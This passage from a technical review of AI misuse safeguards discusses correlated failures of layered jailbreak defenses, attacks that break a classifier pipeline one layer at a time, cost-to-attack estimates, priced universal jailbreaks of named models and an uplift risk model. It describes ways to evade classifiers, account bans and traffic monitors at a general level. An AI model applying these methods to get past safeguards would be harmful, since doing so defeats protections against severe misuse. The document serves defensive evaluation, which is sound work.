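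Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why this could happen in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Even if the teams never influence each other, the chance that two versions both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the independent figure, and the second is the penalty for variation in difficulty. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to recognize, and each filter misses half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each filter then misses 5% of all attacks. Together they miss 2.5%, ten times the independent figure of 0.25%, even though neither filter affects the other.

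Some tasks are harder to attack than others, and an attacker who simply repeats an attempt keeps failing on the hard ones. Because of this variation, assuming independence overestimates the attacker's success over repeated attempts and underestimates it against layered defenses.

Filters built in different ways might miss different attacks. If one tends to catch the attacks that the other misses, the two together can stop more attacks than they would if their failures were independent. A developer might hope for this when combining a filter for odd text with a classifier for harmful meaning, but showing it takes measurement. Alotaibi and Ahmed could find no earlier study that had measured it for any pair of defenses for language models.

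### Seven layers around one model

To measure it, the two researchers compared which of 100 harmful requests got past each of their seven defenses on Vicuna-7B, running each attack three times with different random seeds. Correlations between pairs of the six defenses other than the guard classifier ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, meaning that mostly the same requests got past different defenses.

It is easier to get Vicuna to comply with some harmful requests than with others, which explains this correlation more simply than shared weaknesses among the defenses would. When the researchers ran the same attack repeatedly on the undefended model, the runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. No pair of defenses exceeded that by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise. Adjusting for how difficult each request was removed 71% of the correlation. The result fits Eckhardt and Lee's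 explanation, with most of the variation in difficulty coming from the model.

In that experiment the attacker tailored prompts to each defense separately, but the formula for two filters requires both to receive the same prompt. The researchers therefore also ran 800 attack prompts through every defense. The guard blocked 786 of them, while two other defenses blocked none. Those two had a correlation of 1.0 because both failed whenever the undefended model did. A tester who hadn't run the undefended model on the same prompts could easily have mistaken these inactive defenses for working ones that shared a weakness.

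Finally, they attacked several defenses combined into one system. The table compares the results with an estimate a developer could make without attacking the combination, by counting the requests on which every defense had failed when attacked alone.

| System on Vicuna-7B | Estimated ASR | Measured ASR | ASR of the best single defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six defenses, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
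| All seven defenses | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The six layers together did better than the best single layer, but the improvement was less than half of what was expected. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates (ASRs) would have given a much less accurate estimate, about 14%, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, and multiplying them counts those refusals six times. The researchers also tested four pairs of defenses, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. On the more cautious Llama 2, the six-layer system had an ASR of 6.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.3%.

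With all seven defenses in place, the guard provided nearly all the protection, but how much it provided depended on the attacker. The guard's 3% attack success rate was measured with an attack that recombined stock sentences. The rate was 19% when the attacker was a language model that rewrote its requests, even though this attacker had about a thirtieth of the search budget. Any estimate for the whole stack based on the 3% figure would have been wrong for the second attacker.

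Layering also made the system much less useful. The seven defenses together refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, more than the 60% estimated from testing them one at a time. On another harmless set, they refused 398 of 400. Some of the defenses change the model's input or output, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

These were small, old models, and most of the defenses did almost nothing against the main attack, so the figures won't carry over to a current commercial system. But they do show that testing each layer separately can underestimate the attack success rate, even when the researchers count shared failures instead of just multiplying the success rates for each layer.

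### Breaking a pipeline one layer at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested much more effective layers. They put one classifier before an open model, Qwen3-14B, and another after it. The best version used Gemma 2, another open model, prompted with a few examples. They tested it on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help that could only serve to cause severe harm. The strongest of three existing attack methods, which paraphrases requests persuasively, had an ASR of 0%.

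The researchers had set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for most products. This gave the defender an advantage, and a developer could have been tempted to treat the 0% result as strong evidence.

The researchers then attacked the components one at a time. They assumed that an attacker can tell which component blocked a request, as users of Claude Opus 4 could at the time. They searched for a universal jailbreak against each classifier, combined the results with the paraphrasing attack, and reached an ASR of 71% on the same requests.

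Knowing which layer blocked a request can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a random attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers, independently of the others. An attacker who must beat all three at once needs a million attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt and keep using whatever worked on the earlier layers, each layer takes about 100 attempts, for a total of about 300. So even a developer who has proved that the layers are independent can't safely rely on the product of their rates.

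Hiding this information doesn't solve the whole problem. In another test, the researchers developed the classifier jailbreaks on a similar pipeline that they controlled, then used them on the target, with an attack success rate of 33%. They had chosen the best jailbreaks by testing them on the target's individual components, so the attack was somewhat easier than one with no such access. They think it would also work without that step.

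The pipeline offered some protection. The combined attack succeeded less often against it than the paraphrasing attack did against an undefended model, partly because the added text distracted the model from the harmful request. The 71% figure comes from the best of four combinations. Some developers use classifiers that read the response as the model writes it, and the transfer attack would not have worked on those. But the researchers also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, so the approach isn't limited to their own pipeline.

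McKenzie and colleagues still recommend layers, and suggest ways to make them harder to attack separately:

- Make all refusals look alike, whether they come from a classifier or from the model.
- Run every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it, so that response times don't reveal which one it was.
- Don't give the public access to the classifiers or close relatives of them, for example through open weights or a separate moderation service.
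- Build classifiers that differ from any an attacker could practice on, by training them on private data or starting from an unreleased model.

A developer who follows this advice should also test it by asking a red team to identify which layer blocked each request.

### What to measure before multiplying

A developer should attack each task as many times as the threat model allows and report the share of tasks broken after various numbers of attempts. The developer should also report results for individual tasks, because an attacker may be free to choose the one that is easiest to break. If the threat model allows more attempts than the developer can run, a fitted curve like that of Feng and colleagues can estimate the success rate at higher numbers of attempts, but only for attackers who merely repeat themselves. For attackers who learn, the developer should test with an attacker who sees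 the same feedback they would.

The probability that an attack gets past two layers is always the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate *on the attacks that got past the first*. Measuring that second rate takes more work than testing each filter on its own. If the first filter misses 5% of attacks, a developer needs about 1,180 independent attacks to get 59 that pass it. If the second filter catches all 59, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such attacks is 5%, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%. Testing the two filters together and seeing no successes in about 1,200 attacks would support the same figure directly. Multiplying therefore saves effort only when the developer assumes the filters fail independently instead of checking it.

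Checking whether failures are independent becomes harder as defenses improve, because there are fewer failures to compare. On Llama 2, the guard let through about 1% of attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated how consistently it failed on the same requests from one run to the next, the three correlations were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70, which vary too much to give a useful estimate. For the same reason, a developer with two very strong filters usually can't show that they fail independently. The safety case should then use the attack success rate measured on the assembled system, with its upper bound, even if multiplying the filters' separate rates would give a figure a hundred times lower.

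## Cost to attack as a measure of protection

A defense that every persistent attacker eventually breaks can still prevent harm if most attackers give up first. This is part of premise 4, which holds that harm falls when successful attacks are rarer or take more resources. It may be the best argument many developers have, because red teams have broken nearly every defense they spent enough effort on. To use it, a developer must measure the cost to attack, meaning the time, money or computing power needed to break the defense, and give a reason to think that real attackers won't spend that much.

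### When an attack is worth its cost

Suppose an attack costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p*, and is worth *V* to the attacker if it succeeds. The attack is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

If an exercise would take a pupil an hour to do honestly, a finished answer saves at most an hour. If a jailbreak of the homework tutor takes 40 minutes and works half the time, the pupil spends 40 minutes to save 30 on average, and would be better off doing the exercise.

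The attack success rate (ASR) affects *C* because attackers can try again. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success costs *c*/*p* on average. Cutting the ASR from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes a success ten times as expensive, but at five cents an attempt, that only raises the average cost from $5 to $50. A low ASR deters attackers much better when failure is expensive. If each failed attempt also costs the attacker a $20 account, the same cut raises the average cost from about $2,000 to about $20,000.

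ARI's policy explainer *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) lists difficulty, expense and risk as the three things a defender can raise for an attacker. It notes that extra layers of defense make an attack harder and more expensive but don't increase the attacker's risk of punishment. Someone whose jailbreak fails usually gets only a refusal.

The condition works best for attackers who want money and act alone. Someone who wants to kill many people for ideological reasons may put almost no limit on *V*, so the attack nearly always seems worthwhile. Such a person is limited by money, time and skill, so the developer has to show that *C* exceeds the attacker's resources, which is harder than showing that it exceeds *V*.

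Sharing jailbreaks also weakens deterrence. If a universal jailbreak costs *C* to find and 1,000 people use it, the average cost per user is *C*/1,000, and people who copy it from a forum pay almost nothing. The finder might not want dangerous help, since some people break models for fun or reputation. A developer who relies on attack cost for protection therefore also has to find and fix published jailbreaks quickly.

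Attackers can also switch to another model. If several models could give the help they want, the relevant cost is the lowest cost of breaking any one of them.

### Counting computation

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of the target model, any attacking model and the judge. They ran three attack methods on ten small open models, with up to ten steps per harmful request. The table shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, that each method had used by the time it had broken half the requests.

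| Target model | Gradient method | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model cost 20 times more to break than the smaller one with the gradient method, but only 2.8 times more with templates. An attacker would presumably use the templates, so 2.8 is the better estimate of the added protection.

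The extra safety training on Qwen3 raised the cost of the cheapest attack by only 16%. It also raised the gradient method's attack success rate after ten steps from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only the rewriting attack would have seen that attack's success rate fall from 98% to 75% and missed the increase for the gradient method.

Attackers can also reduce the computing they need by preparing an attack on one model and using it on another. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with the gradient method, the transferred attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests to the target, but the compute-heavy search didn't have to involve the target. The computing needed also differed by up to about fivefold between categories of harm on the same model, so an average can hide the category that takes the least computing to attack.

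None of these costs would deter anybody. A gradient run took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The template runs took less than 20 seconds per request. Even a twentyfold increase may leave the cost to attack negligible, so a safety case should give the absolute cost as well as the ratio.

The count also leaves out human skill, the work of inventing an attack and the price of replacing banned accounts. These probably make up most of the cost of attacking a well-defended commercial system.

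### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 it had found one in every system tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without defenses would give. But the time needed had increased. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system, but over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to develop the new jailbreak needed for another system released six months later.

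Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to break. A safety case for one company's cyber defenses therefore can't rely on the 40-fold improvement.

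The institute attributes the gains to companies' investment in defenses. Across models in a public attack contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the next model will be harder to break just because it is more capable.

Attack time is, as Davies says, a "pretty rough metric". If search times vary as much as waiting times for random events, one search of 7 hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to over 250. The expert had to invent a new attack for the later model, which is probably better evidence of progress than the exact ratio of attack times.

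Seven hours is less than a working day. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. That extra time adds protection if novices have to find their own jailbreaks, but much less if an expert publishes one.

### Thousands of hours, then a few hundred dollars

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a longer testing record than most defenses. They screen conversations for dangerous content, and Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* with figures from the UK institute.

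| Version | Human red teaming | Universal jailbreaks found | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 hours | 0 | many | high |
| First generation | over 3,700 hours | 1 | 0.38% more than before | 23.7% |
| Next generation | over 1,700 hours | 0 | 0.05% | about 1% |

The first generation reduced the attack success rate on a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Its main weakness was that it examined inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could hide harmful content that only became clear when the two were read together. The next generation screens every conversation with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, and sends suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier that examines the input and output together. In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability.

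The newest version's clean record doesn't yet show that it is harder to break than the previous version. If discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours implies with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least about 570 hours on average. The previous version's record of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours gives a higher minimum, about 780 hours. The newest version may well be much stronger, but showing that this way would take more hours.

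Some attacks that got past the earlier classifiers also made the model less useful, lowering its score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. This reduces *V*, because a jailbreak is worth less if the answers are wrong. But Anthropic found that the loss varied between jailbreaks, and newer research cited in FAR.AI's work on jailbreak costs suggests that the loss disappears as models become more capable. A developer should therefore measure the loss before relying on it in a safety case.

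The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated attack on these defenses. The attack uses only whether the classifier blocks each input to gradually find a way to get harmful requests through. It found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers with about 660,000 queries costing $330, and one for the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries costing $210. The jailbreaks also worked on harmful biology questions that weren't used to develop them. With some additional prompting, the answers from Anthropic's system scored 68% on average for technical detail, up from 0% without the attack.

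At $20 an hour, the 3,700 hours of human red teaming would have cost $74,000, and they produced one universal jailbreak. That figure isn't directly comparable to the $330, which leaves out months of research. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, and the institute withheld the code and some details to keep it hard to reproduce. But once somebody has a working program, they can reuse it for little more than the price of the queries, so the high initial cost protects a developer only while few people have the program.

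The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. On ordinary accounts, so many blocked requests would probably have led to bans. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries were blocked, that the developer banned each account after 100 blocked requests, and that a new account cost $20. The attacker would then need 3,300 accounts, which would cost $66,000 in total, or 200 times the price of the queries.

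This is why the institute recommends monitoring across many interactions. A developer can learn very little from a single blocked request, because a biology student might trigger the classifier too. But no student sends hundreds of thousands of requests that are mostly near-copies of one another. A classifier that judges each conversation separately can't detect that pattern, and improving it might only increase the number of queries an attacker needs. A monitor that looks at all the traffic can stop the attacker's search before it succeeds.

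An attacker can respond to bans by spreading queries over many accounts, so the monitor has to recognize related accounts, and identity checks have to make new ones expensive. The monitor also can't detect an attacker practicing on another system, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their own copy of the defenses. Once found, a jailbreak might need only a few queries to use. A safety case that relies on bans should therefore include a test on ordinary accounts with the bans switched on.

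Developers now run automated searches themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time spent looking for universal jailbreaks, as well as systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Even at $1 an hour, the search would have cost over $700,000. This is a serious effort, but it helps estimate the cost to attack only if the developer also reports how many jailbreaks the search found and how much had been spent when each one was found.

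### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI published dollar estimates of the cost to attack four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, into 1,500 attacks. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

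They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if it worked on fewer than half. Attacks that also worked on at least half of a larger sample were run on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

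| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 is an average over all the domains together, and an attack counted if it was universal in just one of them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support that, because it lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

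The first two prices are the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But a real attacker might need only one jailbreak, and many of those found were near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore estimated what an attacker would spend by trying attacks one at a time and stopping at the first universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, this raised the price from $24 to $206. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but an absolute figure in a safety case could be wrong by a factor of nearly nine depending on the formula.

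The grader probably made all four models look somewhat safer than they were. People checked 600 responses and found that it had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. With those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to get an average measured score of 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect attack would average about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The errors are probably smaller for the strongest attacks, since the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. People also checked a random 200 responses from older Claude and GPT models and found no successful attacks, which suggests that the grader missed few successes there.

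The choice of the 75% bar also matters, because an attack that works on half of the requests could be very useful to an attacker who can rephrase the others. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Until developers agree on a scale, two published costs to attack may refer to quite different achievements.

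### Why $14,200 is not the price of breaking Fable 5

No one broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests, so Timm and colleagues could not calculate the cost of a successful attack directly. They instead used the 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is about 3 in 1,000 when none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds. An attacker searching at random should therefore expect to test at least 330 or so combinations to find one that works. Multiplying such a minimum by the price per test gives a minimum cost.

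The $14,200 minimum depends mainly on how much FAR.AI searched. If it had tested ten times as many combinations without success, the minimum would have been about ten times as high, with no change to the models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same minimum in biology, although both were easy to break elsewhere.

It is also a minimum only for people who search in this way. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, so a random searcher would try about 16 combinations before finding one, and the expert would try one or two. The expert's combinations failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol too, but the expert didn't adapt them to either model. Timm and colleagues left out all attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks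 can work especially well against the most robust models.

In tests at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), Franco (2026) counted 702 harmful responses from Fable 5, which an attacking model obtained cheaply and without an expert's help. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, while static attacks, which disguise a request in a fixed way, had almost stopped working. These successes were not universal jailbreaks, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's result, but they show that a search limited to static attacks can miss the kind that works best.

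Even if every attacker had to spend at least $14,200, that wouldn't exclude the novice in Clymer and colleagues' misuse case, who may have almost $30,000. It is fair to conclude from the leaderboard that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to break with common static attacks than the other two models. A developer could cite this as evidence of protection against unskilled attackers who copy such attacks, but would need other evidence for attackers with better methods.

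### Attackers who go elsewhere

FAR.AI's main worry is that if one model refuses someone, they will try another. If Grok 4.5 can help with a task as well as Fable 5 can, getting that help costs closer to Grok 4.5's $58 than to Fable 5's $14,200. Making Fable 5 twice as hard to break would then protect few people.

In a safety case, a developer can argue that its model provides little uplift if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. This may be true for each developer separately, but if all of them used the argument, each could justify weak defenses by pointing to the others. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that every leading model should meet, based on defenses that some companies already use.

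The argument also fails when a model can do something dangerous that the others can't. Attackers can't get that help from a weaker model, so the cost of breaking the strongest one matters a great deal. This advantage is temporary, though, because the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. Anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't take back the copies.

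The institute therefore sees strong defenses as a way to gain time. It calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which hospitals, companies and governments can prepare for the capability before attackers can easily use it. A defense that attackers always break eventually can still be worth having, provided somebody uses the time to prepare. A safety case based on this argument should include estimates of how long the delay will last and what will be ready when it ends.

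### How much a defender should spend

Developers can also raise the cost to attack by finding and fixing weaknesses, but they may never finish. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that steady testing and repair eventually stops each attack, if every weakness has a lasting chance of being found and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. But if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, there may always be some attack that works. They therefore ask how much a defender should invest to make searching for a working attack unprofitable.

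In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender first chooses the rate *m* at which it finds and fixes a weakness before an attacker uses it, and the rate *μ* at which it repairs a successful break-in. The attacker then chooses how much effort to put in. Each unit of effort costs *c* and adds *r* to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness. A successful break-in earns the attacker *v* per unit of time until the defender repairs it.

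A small first unit of effort gives the attacker a chance of about *r*/*m* of finding the weakness first. The attack then lasts 1/*μ* on average, so the effort earns about *v* × *r*/(*m* × *μ*). Further effort earns less per unit. The attacker therefore doesn't bother at all if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r*/*c*.

Doubling the cost of an attacker's effort halves the protection that testing and repair must provide. A program that lets attackers search twice as fast cancels this gain, which is one reason to worry about automated attacks.

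Deterring an attacker can cost a defender more than accepting some risk of a break-in. In one of the paper's examples, *v* is 4, all the other quantities start at 1, and each unit of time under attack costs the defender 8. Without further investment, the attacker succeeds half the time and the expected loss is 4. If raising *m* by one unit costs 1.5 and raising *μ* by one costs 2, the paper's formulas give 3.43 as the lowest cost of deterring the attacker. The defender could instead spend 1.40, accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in, and expect to lose 1.63, for a total of 3.03. A defender who only wants to minimize its own costs would choose the second option.

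The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the model to real attacks. The model also suits some threats better than others. An attacker who controls a company's email assistant loses access when the company repairs it, so faster repair reduces what the attack is worth. Someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon keeps them, so a later repair doesn't reduce what that person gained. Only *m* and the cost of effort can deter that kind of attack.

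The model also includes only the defender's own losses. If the cost per unit of time were 16 instead of 8, deterrence would be cheaper in the same example. When most of the harm from a jailbreak would fall on people outside the company, a developer that counts only its own losses could rationally settle for protection that is much too low for everyone else. A safety case that justifies spending on defenses this way has to include outsiders' losses too.

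## Turning red-team results into an estimate of risk

A defense that takes 20 weeks to break will stop someone who gives up after 10 weeks, but not someone who persists for a year. To translate a delay into an amount of harm, as premise 4 requires, a developer also has to estimate how many people will try, how long they will keep going and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Clymer and colleagues work through this calculation for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly recommends that safety tests in general use calibrated probabilities instead of raw frequencies and define risk as severity multiplied by likelihood.

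### The requests and the red team

The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests. These should cover every stage of the attacker's project, in about the proportions that a real attacker would need. The people who build the defenses don't see the requests, so that they can't tune the defenses to them. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to a red team, the developer can replace them with safer ones, but then has to show that the replacements are a fair test, for example by training the model to refuse them as thoroughly as the originals.

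The red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members can word a request however they like, split it into parts, and assemble an answer from several replies. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker mostly needs answers in the order the project requires. They can find or buy any jailbreak that a novice could.

Pay should also motivate red-teamers, because a bored red team makes a defense look stronger than it is. The hypothetical developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and drops those who do much worse than the others. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because shareholders profit if the model passes. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty program, which pays only for fulfilled requests.

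The test produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the defenses. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, which is one reason they prefer to run the tests continuously.

### Bans and patches

If the developer actually banned red-teamers, they would spend much of their time replacing accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. So in the main test, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when the system would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

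Suppose a red-teamer spends 30 hours getting 20 requests answered and triggers four bans, and the separate team needs 15 hours for each new account. The developer would record 30 + 4 × 15 = 90 hours, two-thirds of it from the bans. If an attacker could buy a stolen account in a few minutes, the total would fall to about 30 hours, so the experts' adjustment could change the estimate more than the red team's findings do.

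The test also has to treat the developer's daily retraining on new jailbreaks realistically. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request before the next update, but a real novice could use only a few answers a day because the rest of the project also takes time. The developer therefore updates the defenses in the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test the updates properly, the developer can make several variations of one jailbreak, give them to different red-teamers and treat each as a separate trial.

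### The uplift model

The calculation needs the following quantities:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *f*(*t*) is the probability density of *t*, the time an attacker puts into an attempt.
- *p*_none(*t*), *p*_pre(*t*) and *p*_post(*t*) are the chances that an attempt of length *t* succeeds with no AI assistant, with an undefended one and with a defended one.
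- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per week to an undefended assistant.
- *E*(*r*) is the total time an attacker spends evading the defenses to get *r* requests answered.

Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and *p*_none. They estimate *p*_pre and *Q* from tests of the undefended model's dangerous capabilities, and the red team provides *E*. A developer therefore has to test the model both with and without its defenses. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticized most AI companies for reporting only one or the other.

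With an undefended assistant, an attacker needs *r*/*Q* weeks to make *r* requests. With a defended one, the attacker needs an extra *E*(*r*) to get equally far, so

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

A novice who makes 10 requests a week needs 10 weeks to make 100. If evading the defenses for those requests takes another 20 weeks, the novice has the same chance of success at week 30 as they would have had at week 10 without the defenses, so the defenses delay the whole project but don't make it impossible.

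The expected damage per year with the defended assistant is

*R*_post = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_post(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where the integral runs over all lengths of time from zero up. It averages the chance of success over how long different attackers persist. The damage to expect without any assistant is

*R*_none = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and the uplift is *U* = *R*_post − *R*_none.

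Clymer and colleagues print the formula for *R*_none with *p*_pre where *p*_none should be. This is almost certainly a misprint, because they define *p*_none as the chance of success without an assistant but never use it in the equations. Anyone who copied the formula would be comparing the defended assistant with the undefended one, so any defense that slowed attackers down would appear to make the world safer than having no assistant.

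### A worked example

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, half lasting 10 weeks and half lasting 30. With an undefended assistant, the short attempts succeed 1% of the time and the long ones 5%. The expected number of successes is 50 × 1% + 50 × 5% = 3 per year.

Now suppose attackers have to search for 20 weeks to find a jailbreak before they get any help. The 30-week attackers have 10 weeks left for useful work, so their chance falls to 1%. The 10-week attackers give up before they find anything, so their chance falls to zero. The expected number of successes is then 0.5, and multiplying it by *D* gives the expected damage. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, nobody has to search any more, and the expected number of successes rises back towards 3.

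To get the uplift, the developer has to subtract the successes that would happen without the assistant. If the short attempts would succeed 0.2% of the time without it and the long ones 0.6%, the baseline is 0.4 successes a year. The defenses reduce the uplift from 2.6 successes a year to 0.1.

But 0.1 is too optimistic. The formula assumes the 10-week attackers spend all their time on jailbreaks, so it gives them no chance of success. They would have had a 0.2% chance if they had ignored the assistant, and some of them would presumably realize this. A cautious developer could give each attacker the higher of *p*_post and *p*_none. That adds 0.1 successes from the short attempts and doubles the uplift to 0.2.

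The estimate is also sensitive to the other inputs. The table uses the formula as written and assumes that, with an undefended assistant, the chance of success rises steadily from 1% at 10 weeks to 5% at 30 weeks.

| Change to the example | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Evasion takes 10 weeks instead of 20 | 1.5 |
| Half of attackers evade at once and half need 40 weeks | 1.5 |
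| Long attempts last 50 weeks instead of 30 | 2.5 |
| Evasion takes one day | almost 3 |

When half of the attackers evade the defenses immediately, the average delay is still 20 weeks, but the expected number of successes is three times as high. Clymer and colleagues define *E*(*r*) as a random quantity, so a developer should average the risk over its possible values instead of using only the mean delay.

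If the long attempts last 50 weeks, the same defense prevents far less. A red team can't measure how long real attackers will persist, and there have been few attempts of this kind to learn from. The developer therefore has to rely on experts' guesses for a number that can change the result fivefold.

One day may sound unfairly short, but it is longer than the seven hours or so that the UK AI Security Institute's expert needed.

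### From attack success rates to weeks

The uplift model uses time, but developers more often publish attack success rates. To convert a success rate into time, a developer needs to know how long each attempt takes and whether a successful jailbreak works again on the next request.

Suppose each try takes five minutes and succeeds independently of the others. With an ASR of 1%, an attacker needs 100 tries on average, or about 8 hours, for the first success. The table shows the average time an attacker working 40 hours a week would spend evading the defense for a project that requires 100 answers.

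| ASR per try | New jailbreak for every request | One jailbreak for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 weeks | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 4 years | 2 weeks |

If the attacker has to start again with every request, an ASR of 1% causes about the same delay as in the worked example, and an ASR of 0.1% would make nearly all attackers give up before they finish. (This delay is spread over the project, so the 10-week attackers would complete about three weeks' worth of useful work, and their chance of success wouldn't be quite zero.) If one jailbreak works for every request, even an ASR of 0.1% delays the attacker by only two weeks. The expected number of successes in the example would then be at least 2.3 a year, compared with 3 for the undefended assistant.

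The same tenfold reduction in attack success rate could prevent almost all of the harm or very little of it. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure curves of requests against time. If the curve rises steadily, each request needs its own jailbreak. If it stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply, the red-teamer has probably found a universal jailbreak.

### The claims and the evidence for them

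The developer organizes the results into a safety case with these main claims:

- C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a set threshold.
- C1: The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- C2: If the defenses stay in place and the developer follows its response policies, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
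- C3: The defenses will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

C1 and C2 limit the case to novices on one pathway, and C3 is the claim that the defenses stay in use. If all three are true, C0 follows.

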